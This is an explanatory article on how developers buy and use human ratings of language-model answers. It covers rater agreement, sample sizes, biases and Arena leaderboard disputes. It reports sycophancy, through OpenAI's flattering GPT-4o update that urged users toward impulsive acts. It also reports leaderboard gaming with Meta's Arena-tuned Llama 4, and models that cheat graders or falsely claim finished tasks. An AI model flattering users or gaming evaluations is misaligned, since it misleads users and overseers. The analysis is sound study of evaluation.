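If 100 raters spend two minutes on each comparison, they can finish 10,000 comparisons in less than three and a half hours. But delivery typically takes six weeks, and that period begins only after the developer has found a vendor, signed a contract and agreed on the instructions.

Finding a vendor can be slow for a newcomer, because vendors prioritize customers with large budgets and well-known names. The instructions then have to cover awkward cases as well as ordinary ones. Vendors also schedule their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a developer that wants mathematics or programming data has to book a slot, and can't always postpone the work if its model isn't ready. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

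Once work begins, the vendor sends a batch of data each week. The developer has to train on each batch and test the result quickly to give the vendor useful feedback before the next one. Lambert aims for the data to be visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week.

The model keeps changing while raters work. If they compare answers from version 3 and the developer is on version 4 by the time the ratings arrive, those ratings contain no information about version 4's new mistakes. Lee and colleagues describe the same problem within a single training run, where the reward model's scores become less dependable as the language model's answers become less like the ones raters saw.

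Ratings go out of date as the model's answers change, so developers can collect new ones and retrain the reward model at intervals. This is one reason to buy data in batches. Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. Lee and colleagues tried a faster method, in which an AI judge scores each new answer during training, without a reward model. This avoids the delay of collecting ratings and retraining, but it removes people from that part of the process. Example answers written by people don't go out of date in the same way, because they don't depend on what the current model produces.

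Slow progress on the model can waste ratings too. When Lambert's team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, first bought human preferences, it did so on a six-week schedule. The team wasn't prepared enough to improve its test results meaningfully with the early batches. The contract kept running, so in the final weeks raters were still comparing answers from models in which the team had little confidence. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on such datasets without using them in a final model, and he treats this as a normal cost of the business.

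An automated test avoids most of this delay once somebody has built it. A developer can run it on a new version overnight, change the training and run it again the next day. In six weeks, the developer could repeat that cycle dozens of times, compared with six times using weekly batches of human ratings. But the test is slow to build. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to make sure a model can't cheat a grader. The developer does this work before testing starts and can then reuse the test until it leaks or becomes too easy.

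## How far do raters agree, and how many ratings are enough?

Raters disagree often enough that a single rating is weak evidence about an answer. In recent studies, their agreement ranges from slightly better than chance to almost perfect, and it tends to be higher when the question is narrow. A developer can still tell which of two models people prefer, because individual disagreements partly cancel out over many comparisons. Reliably detecting a 55% win rate takes about 800 comparisons, and detecting a 52% win rate takes about 4,900. Both numbers are higher if several raters judge the same prompt.

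### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers to which two raters give the same label. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters check the same 100 chatbot answers for harmful content:

| | Rater 2: harmless | Rater 2: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: harmless | 78 | 10 | 88 |
| Rater 1: harmful | 10 | 2 | 12 |
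| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The two raters give the same label to 80 of the 100 answers, so their percentage agreement is 80%. But rater 1 marks 12 answers as harmful, and rater 2 agrees on only two of them. The other 78 agreements are on answers that both raters call harmless.

Cohen's kappa (κ), which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for agreement that could arise by luck. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measures of agreement, gives the formula:

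κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the agreement the raters actually reached. P_e is the agreement they would reach on average if each handed out labels at random, in the same proportions as before. Both raters called 88% of the answers harmless, so by luck alone they would both say "harmless" 77.4% of the time (0.88 × 0.88) and both say "harmful" 1.4% of the time (0.12 × 0.12). That makes P_e 78.9%:

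κ = (0.80 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) ≈ 0.05

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. If the raters had instead used each label for half of the answers and still agreed on 80, P_e would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. The ratings would then be far more useful for telling harmful answers from harmless ones, even though the percentage agreement is the same.

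When one label is rare, a few answers can change kappa a lot. If the two raters had agreed on four harmful answers instead of two, and disagreed on nine in each direction instead of ten, percentage agreement would rise only to 82%, but kappa would go from 0.05 to 0.20. James recommends reporting a confidence interval for this reason, and describes an alternative measure, Gwet's AC1, that tends to be more stable in such cases.

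Many studies use Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale but also works with more than two raters or with missing ratings. It can also treat 3 against 4 on a five-point scale as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. Alpha and percentage agreement can rank studies differently. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had researchers record how published papers described their human ratings and other labelling work. The researchers matched exactly 79.2% of the time, with an alpha of 0.585. Two people who labelled 280 items for *SurveyReview* (2026), a benchmark about survey articles, matched less often, 75% of the time, but had a higher alpha of 0.74. Their labels were less lopsided than some of those in the other study, where no paper reported the raters' political orientation. The researchers agreed perfectly on that point, but this doesn't show whether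 they would have agreed on a paper that did report it.

### How much raters agree in practice

Judging whether a chatbot's reply suits a conversation is close to the everyday work of many raters. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) studied this task on a large scale in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, using a dataset called UPHELD. Upwork, the freelance platform where all three work, hired professional writers to script conversations such as a customer cancelling a subscription or a novice following a recipe. Language models then wrote alternative versions of individual turns. For each alternative, five raters saw the conversation so far and both versions of the turn, without knowing where either came from. They scored how closely the two versions matched in content, on a five-point scale, and in style, on a three-point scale. They also said whether the model's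 version was a reasonable way to continue.

In one example, a user with a broken printer asks how to check whether it is the default printer. The writer answers in two sentences, while the model gives a long list of steps. One rater gave the model's reply 3 out of 5 for content, called the styles different and judged the reply reasonable. Under the rating instructions, a reply that covered everything in the writer's version but was wordier could score at most 3 for content, and raters had to decide for themselves whether to go lower.

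Average kappa was 0.33, and all five raters agreed on about 25% of the items. Subasic and colleagues call this moderate agreement, though on the most widely used scale "moderate" starts at 0.41. The raters agreed most on two kinds of test reply that the researchers had planted, one a rewording of the writer's own turn and the other a random piece of text. They agreed less on the ordinary replies, where the right score was less obvious, so carelessness probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement.

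The 25% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was. If five raters each answered "reasonable" at random 80% of the time, all five would agree on about 33% of the replies by chance. If they picked at random from a five-point scale, they would all agree on fewer than 0.2%. The number of raters also matters, because a single dissenter breaks unanimity. *STABLEVAL* (2026) analyses ratings of answers to MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, with about seven ratings per answer. Raters were unanimous on 16.6% of the answers, while pairs of raters agreed 53% of the time on average.

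Agreement can be lower still. For *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled the outcomes of 90 research abstracts. They agreed 41–44% of the time, with a kappa of 0.17. The study proposes using fewer labels and defining each by conditions that a reader can check. It also proposes measuring human agreement before scoring any AI judge against the labels, because comparing a judge with people who barely agree with each other doesn't show how good it is.

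Raters agree much more on narrower questions. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts*, asked two trained raters to mark which of 17 story elements appeared in 64 spoken stories. The raters had practised together on eight other stories, and a scoring guide gave examples of acceptable wording for each element. Their overall kappa was 0.872. They agreed perfectly on whether the speaker had mentioned a time, such as "once upon a time". Kappa fell to 0.73 for whether the speaker had described a character's attempt to do something, because the raters had to distinguish saying that a dog "was grabbing" the sausages from saying that it "wanted" or "ate" them.

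A rubric can bring ratings of chatbots closer to that level. In *ProactBench* (2026), raters who scored model responses against a rubric reached an alpha of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.76). They agreed most where the rubric referred to concrete details of the conversation. These studies used different raters, labels and measures, so the figures don't prove that a narrower question caused the higher agreement. But Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a single study with the same two raters.

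Papers often leave out how far the raters agreed, especially when the purpose of the labelling was to evaluate a model. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found this after using a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers described the raters' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks but gave information about their training for only 18.7%.

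### Raters can agree and still be wrong

High agreement is evidence of reliability, but it doesn't prove validity, as the raters who all chose the goldfish poem with the nicer verse show. James points out that biased or oversimplified guidelines can also produce high agreement. Tight deadlines can too, if hurried raters all rely on the same superficial clue.

In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), linguistics students read transcripts of TED talks and decided whether each sentence expressed an evaluation, such as a feeling or a judgement of someone's character. On talks about entertainment, the students agreed with each other about as well as on any other subject, with a kappa above 0.5. But when the researchers added an experienced linguist's labels, agreement on entertainment was among the lowest of any subject. The students had apparently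 settled on a shared idea of evaluation that differed from the one in the theory they had studied.

The linguist is only one person, and she labelled a sample of 40 sentences per subject, so she, rather than the students, may have been wrong about some of them. The students' agreement couldn't have settled who was right. Showing that raters are measuring what they are meant to measure requires outside evidence, such as a written definition or the results of using the answers.

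### How many comparisons a win rate needs

If model A wins 55 of 100 comparisons against model B, the developer has learned very little, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. Once the developer decides how often it is willing to be wrong, it can calculate in advance how many comparisons to buy.

Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference between models that are equally good, and want an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a real difference of the size they care about. If model A's true win rate is p and each comparison is a win or a loss, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p), which is close to 0.25 when p is near 50%. Over n independent comparisons, the observed win rate therefore has a standard error (its typical distance from the true rate) of about √(0.25/n).

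For the 5% level, the observed win rate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For the result to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true win rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

p − 0.5 = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.25/n)

Solving for n gives the number of comparisons:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

The table below applies the formula to four win rates and gives the cost at $1 and $10 a rating, both within Lambert's range for 2026.

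| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | $19,600 | $196,000 |
| 52% | 4,900 | $4,900 | $49,000 |
| 55% | 784 | $784 | $7,840 |
| 60% | 196 | $196 | $1,960 |

Halving the margin over 50% quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Large improvements are therefore cheap to confirm, but confirming a small one can cost more than it is worth, particularly if the work needs experts. At $150 for an hour-long comparison by a professional, even the comparisons in the 55% row would cost nearly $118,000.

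These numbers assume that the comparisons are independent, which they aren't if several raters judge the same two answers. If one answer is clearly better, five raters will tend to choose it, and the fifth choice adds little to the first four. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the number of ratings by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of ratings per prompt and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two raters' choices on the same prompt. When there are only two options and both raters choose each equally often, ρ equals kappa. UPHELD's kappa of 0.33 is a plausible value to try, although its raters weren't choosing a winner. With five raters per prompt, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.33 = 2.32. Detecting a 55% win rate would then take about 1,820 ratings on 364 prompts, compared with 784 ratings at one per prompt. Detecting a 52% win rate would take about 11,370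 ratings, costing $11,370 at $1 each or $113,700 at $10 each.

The more raters agree, the less information each extra rating of the same item adds. If all five raters always made the same choice, ρ would be 1, and the developer would be paying for four ratings that added no information.

The correction can be large in real evaluations. GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model cover 220 tasks, with nine comparisons for each. If all the comparisons were independent, they would be enough to reliably detect a win rate about three percentage points from 50%. If results on the same task had a correlation of 0.33, the 1,980 comparisons would be worth about 544 independent ones, and the smallest reliably detectable gap would be about six points. The true correlation may be higher or lower, since the nine comparisons cover three separate attempts by the model.

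### More prompts or more raters?

The design effect suggests that a developer with a fixed budget should buy one rating for each of many prompts. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested this with machine translation. Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents from English into German and Chinese, and three of them rated each translation. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They called two simulated studies stable if every significant difference between translation systems in one study pointed the same way in the other.

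In both languages, studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per document and half as many documents. The translators often disagreed about individual documents, but much of the disagreement averaged out. For Chinese, the correlation between two translators' rankings of the systems was 0.29 on a typical document, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It rose to 0.85 across all the documents they shared.

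The assignment of translations to raters also matters, because a strict rater will lower the score of whichever system's translations they happen to rate. Riley and colleagues found that giving all the systems' translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled stability for German, compared with assigning them freely. Pairwise comparisons have the same advantage, because one person always judges both answers. In the simulated studies that assigned translations freely, adjusting for each rater's average score and spread recovered some of the lost stability.

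The results come from experienced translators, and the researchers had at most three ratings of each translation. They also measured whether a repeated study would give the same ranking, which a consistently biased study would do too. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a more theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt, who also found that, under certain assumptions about binary comparisons, a large enough budget is better spent on labelling more items than on relabelling the same ones.

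Some researchers instead recommend more raters per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) simulated rating budgets for datasets in which people had labelled things like toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough to tell a better model from a worse one on at least one performance measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for Google Research, concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

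Their simulations assumed that each item had a new group of raters. But the same people usually rate many items, so a rater who finds everything offensive affects the results for every item they rate. Adding raters dilutes this effect, which adding items doesn't remove. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this using DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They simulated one model whose labels matched the raters' and another with 30% of its labels altered at random, and looked for the cheapest way to tell the two apart.

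When the researchers compared how closely each model reproduced the spread of the raters' opinions, 1,000 ratings were enough. The best number of raters per conversation was 40 if the simulation ignored that raters judged more than one conversation, and 100 if it included this. With 40 raters per conversation, 1,000 ratings cover 25 conversations, but with 100 they cover only ten. The researchers tried no number above 100, so the best number could be higher. Ten conversations is a very small sample of what people discuss with a chatbot, so a developer would be unwise to judge a model's safety from them.

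Most of the conflict comes from the studies' different aims. Riley and colleagues wanted to know which system was better on average, so a rater's error on one document mattered little as long as errors evened out across documents. A developer measuring the spread of opinion needs to know how people divide on each item, so averaging across items doesn't help. Suppose 30% of people would find a particular answer harmful. With five raters, there is a 17% chance that none objects and an 84% chance that the majority vote is "harmless". The typical error in the estimated share who find it harmful is about 20 percentage points with five raters, 7 with 40 and just under 5 with 100.

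Korn and Welty draw the same distinction, advising more items if the goal is to match the majority vote and more raters if the goal is to capture the range of opinion. The later study supports this advice only in part. On a dataset of toxic social media comments, the best number of raters for matching the most common label was one, whether or not the simulation tracked individual raters. On DICES it was 40 either way, and detecting the difference between the two models took 5,000 ratings. When the researchers made the weaker model 20% worse instead of 30%, even 50,000 ratings weren't enough once they accounted for shared raters. This is probably because opinion on some conversations is nearly evenly split, so a small group of raters can easily produce the wrong majority.

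A developer may also need a dependable score for each individual answer, for example to build a set of trusted ratings for checking other raters. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, gives the reliability of an average of k ratings when a single rating has reliability r:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.33, the average of five ratings has a reliability of 0.71, and the average of 15 has 0.88. That fits an earlier finding by Yvette Graham and colleagues, which Riley and colleagues cite, that each stretch of translation needed at least 15 ratings from non-experts.

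Prompts are not always free, either. If an expert has to write each task, it makes sense to collect more than one rating for it, even when the aim is only an average. The number of ratings per task that gives the most precise average for the money is:

√((cost of a task / cost of a rating) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

With a $200 task, a $10 rating and a correlation of 0.33, this comes to about six ratings per task. If a task costs the same as a rating, it is between one and two. Developers rarely know the correlation in advance, but they can estimate it from a pilot in which several people rate the same tasks, then decide how to spend the rest of the budget.

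## Do ratings measure the quality they are meant to measure?

Ratings are a good guide to quality when one answer is clearly better and the rater knows enough to see why. When the difference is small or hard to check, confident wording, length and flattery also influence ratings, and some ratings reflect no opinion. Buying more ratings won't correct a bias that the raters share.

### Ratings without an opinion behind them

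In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave largely unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. They seemed to have no settled view, and later researchers suggested that such people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people do the same when developers pay them to rate AI outputs. Developers who use RLHF assume that a rater has a preference and that the task captures it. Researchers have put far more effort into combining raters' preferences than into checking whether those preferences exist.

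Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers out of 100. In each row, one rater scored the same answer more than once.

| What lies behind the rating | Example | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine preference, though perhaps an unsettled one | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | Train on it |
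| A preference made up on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| A fault in the measurement | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| No opinion | 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | Exclude it or give it less weight |

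The same reader could find the reply about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive the next, and both scores would reflect real qualities of the reply. Ghafouri and colleagues think developers can often use such ratings, since a rater who picks answer A in 75% of settings has a weak preference for A. But a rater has almost nothing to judge in a greeting, so the average of scores of 10, 50 and 100 is meaningless.

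Nobody can tell from a single rating which kind it is. The developer has to collect the same person's judgement again under slightly different conditions:

- Repeat the item later. A rater who gives a very different score probably had no opinion.
- Reword the item without changing its meaning. If the score changes, the rater probably built the preference from whatever the wording brought to mind. People make different choices about a treatment with a "90% survival rate" and one with a "10% mortality rate" for the same reason.
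- Swap the order of the two answers. A rater who always picks the one on the left is taking a shortcut.
- Compare related items. A rater with a real view about privacy should apply it to other privacy questions.

Repetition needs some care with the arithmetic, because people who guess will sometimes repeat themselves by luck. Suppose a rater has a firm preference on a share s of the pairs and tosses a mental coin on the rest. The expected share of repeated choices is:

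s + (1 − s) / 2

A rater who repeats 80% of their choices therefore has a firm preference on only about 60% of the pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend leaving at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, so that raters don't just remember their first answer. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 job.

A rater can pass every consistency test and still measure the wrong thing. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may rate consistently. Their disagreement will look like a difference in values, although they are answering different questions. Interviewing the raters can reveal this, but having them rate the same items again can't.

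### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had scored similar material twice, and treated a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of scores (20%) were inconsistent. In a robustness check in the same paper, which uses the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent, which is hard to reconcile with the 20% figure. The smaller count also includes 70 pairs in which the prompts matched exactly but the chatbot's replies did not, so the rater may have had a good reason to score them differently.

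Only 44 of the 136 cases involved the same prompt, reply and model. The scores in these cases differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35. The researchers judged that 25 cases reflected no opinion, 14 a preference made up on the spot, four a fault in the measurement and one a genuine but unsettled view. The 25 no-opinion cases were all 18 cases of small talk, such as greetings and thanks, and seven of the eight factual questions. This pattern is partly a result of the method, because the researchers considered the type of content when they classified each case. They also chose the 44 cases because the scores differed, so these cases can't show how often ratings reflect no opinion.

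Raters usually give similar scores to the same request in different words, but not always. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. A rater's scores for the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to "override boron control systems" in a nuclear reactor while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by "manipulating boron levels" while suppressing automatic shutdown.

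In four other pairs, one prompt was worse than the other. In one of these, the milder prompt was for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and the worse one was for a description of days of systematic abuse, with injuries. A rater scored the milder prompt 100 and the worse one 6. In 8% of the ratings across the four pairs, the milder prompt scored more than 15 points higher. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, though it is hard to think of a view about nuclear safety that would justify both 100 and 0. Seven pairs are also too few to show how the problem varies by subject.

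Careless raters could explain some of these inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness isn't the only cause, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and the kind of content.

### Does removing inconsistent raters remove minority views?

According to the paper's summary, removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts average ratings by about 13 points out of 100. The analysis in its appendix supports smaller effects.

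To measure inconsistency across the whole dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy. They then calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores within a theme are as scattered as a random selection of their scores. The researchers split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. On average, the more consistent half rated the prompts 13.19 points more harmful. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, half that difference.

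To reach verdicts, the researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of the raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Panels from the less consistent half differed on 11 prompts. The 18.6% figure appears to be the sum of the two. Some verdicts would also change with a randomly chosen half of the raters, because opinion on some prompts is almost evenly split.

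A deeper problem is that the ratio treats any spread of scores within a theme as inconsistency, even though PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts ranging from benign to harmful. Suppose one prompt asks how to teach children about online safety and another asks how to gain a child's trust online. A rater who scores them 5 and 95 would look less consistent than one who scores both 90, despite having made a useful distinction between them. The second rater would also look stricter, so this effect may account for part of the link between consistency and strictness.

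Filtering by this ratio therefore risks removing the legitimate view that fewer things are harmful. It doesn't seem to single out a social group, since the raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits barely predicted their ratios. But a developer who used it would end up with a stricter standard of harm without choosing it.

Other common filters carry a similar risk. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three methods for finding raters with unusual answer patterns. On subjective tasks, removing more raters usually reduced the range of opinion without improving the detection of spammers (people who answer without doing the task). Many spammers looked much like everyone else, and the ones the methods could reliably identify tended to give fixed answers. Honest raters with unusual opinions looked more suspicious. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a method for separating spam from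 systematic disagreement between groups. In simulations, it recovered most of the minority group's labels, but less accurately than the majority's. Its accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% on average as the share of spam rose from 0 to 25%.

Repeating items avoids much of this problem because it compares raters' answers with their own earlier ones instead of with other people's. Someone who always rates swearing as harmless will pass, even if few others agree. A spammer who gives every item 50 will also pass, so the developer still needs a few items with an obvious right answer. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether this kind of filtering produces a better model.

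### Confident answers look more accurate

Language models have written fluently for years, so fluency is no longer a good sign of quality. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked untrained evaluators to rate passages by people and by models on a scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". The evaluators distinguished GPT-3's text from human text no better than chance. Raters now have to judge qualities that take longer to check, such as factual accuracy.

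Ratings of overall quality often give too little weight to factual errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers score the overall quality of 900 texts, including summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A separate group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less.

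They also planted replies that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, even though the instructions said to judge factuality separately. Once workers had decided that a reply was bad, they seem to have found other faults with it. Asking about accuracy separately therefore doesn't guarantee that raters will judge it independently.

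In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid those instructions from the raters. The three researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the authoritative replies. The cautious replies contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones by the researchers' count, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the sample, so their count isn't a neutral standard.

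Scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Part of this could be legitimate, since a good answer may deserve a confident tone. But training on such ratings can make a model more persuasive without making it more correct.

### Length and flattery

In Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2025), crowdworkers, experts and language models compared deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Bad grammar is easier to notice than a factual error such as a wrong date, which a reader can catch only by knowing the right one.

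Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, yet people preferred its answers to human ones 39% of the time. The study's researchers attributed this to the length and chatty style of ChatGPT's answers. People still chose the human answer more often, so style only partly made up for the errors.

Flattery is harder to detect because the user is often the one being flattered. AI researchers use the term sycophancy for the tendency to flatter or agree too readily. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that training models to satisfy people's preferences can make them more sycophantic at the expense of truth. OpenAI ran into the problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged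 them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the sycophantic update. It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users.

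OpenAI made several changes at once, including to the model's memory of past conversations, so the case doesn't prove that users' clicks alone caused the flattery. It does show that ratings can accurately reflect whether users like an answer but mislead about whether the answer is good. The users probably did like the answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who is told that their plan to quit their job is brilliant can click thumbs-up long before they find out whether the plan was a good one.

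### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena's visitors write their own prompts and vote without knowing which two models they are comparing. The site could rank models by their win rates, but a model that mostly faced weak opponents would then look too strong. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which takes the opponents' strength into account. Arena's scale follows chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1:

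P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another has a 64% chance of winning a vote between them, and one with a 10-point lead has a 51.4% chance. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the overall ranking with 1,507 points and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505, according to a weekly summary on 凤凰网. That gap implies a win rate of 50.3%, which would take about 237,000 direct comparisons to detect reliably. Fable 5 had received about 27,000 votes and Opus 4.6 about 72,000. According to the summary, gaps this small should be treated as ties, and the scores reflect users' preferences, not absolute ability.

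Style affects those preferences. In August 2024 Arena's operators asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how they adjusted for the length of answers and for formatting such as headings and lists, after which the ranking changed. The method adds style to the Bradley-Terry formula from the first section:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B + β × d)))

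Here d is the difference in style between the two answers, and β is how strongly style influences voters, which the operators estimate from the votes. Suppose two models are equally good but A's answers are longer, so β × d is 0.3. A will win 57% of the votes, and the adjustment will attribute the extra wins to length instead of raising A's score. Arena found that length mattered most and formatting had a much smaller effect. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the adjustment to emojis and emotional tone.

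The adjustment doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail. If A's answers are longer because they cover an exception that B's leave out, the method may take away credit that A deserves. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with tone, since cheerful answers may also tend to be better. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for loading time. This adjustment is safer because a delay has nothing to do with what the answer says.

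### The dispute over Llama 4

In early April 2025, Meta's model Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena, which puzzled people who had tried it and didn't find it that good. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had apparently entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that was different from the one available to users. Surge AI reports that when the Arena version was asked for the time, it produced bullet points, bold text and emojis but didn't answer.

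Surge AI also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate expected if visitors had voted at random. It is hard to believe that votes across the whole site are no better than random, and the figure depends heavily on how Surge AI chose the 500. The company also has a commercial reason to criticise free ratings, because it sells expert ones.

Later that month, Singh and colleagues published a broader criticism based on 2 million votes. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose to publish only their best result. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on Arena, and the paper discloses this.

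Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If 27 identical models were each scored with a typical error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. To test this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

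Arena replied that the gap between the identical models was ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlapped. This is correct, but a developer who chooses the highest of several scores is exploiting that noise. Arena's better argument is that voting continues after release, which lowers a score that was high by luck. It estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as more votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had given much larger figures from a simulation, but their paper reports the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena also objected that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary.

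Fresh votes don't remove the other advantage of private testing. A developer with 27 versions that really differ can find the one Arena's visitors like best, and visitors will continue to prefer it. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. Whether it is a benefit depends on how closely visitors' tastes match the quality the developer's customers need, and the Maverick case suggests that the match can be poor.

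Singh and colleagues also objected to unequal access to Arena's data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 30%. When they trained a model with more Arena data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that an AI judge scores that test, so the result doesn't show that human voters would have preferred the model.

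Arena denied favouring anyone, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as its systems could handle. The blogger Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response on social media had ignored the problem of picking the best score, which he considered the most interesting point in the paper. Arena addressed the problem in a longer reply and promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised to label a released model's score provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes if its developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

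The dispute hasn't hurt Arena's business. By June 2026 it had collected more than 82 million votes, according to Arena, and in October investors valued it at $3.1 billion. Since September 2025 it has sold detailed evaluations based on visitors' feedback to AI developers and other companies, so it earns money from companies whose models it ranks. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena has also added a ranking for alignment, or how far models behave as people intend. It covers whether a model does things the user didn't ask for, attributes statements to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task. These questions are narrower than which answer is better. In the preliminary results OpenAI's models did best, while Claude Fable, which had led the overall ranking a month earlier, came ninth.

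### When ratings are sound

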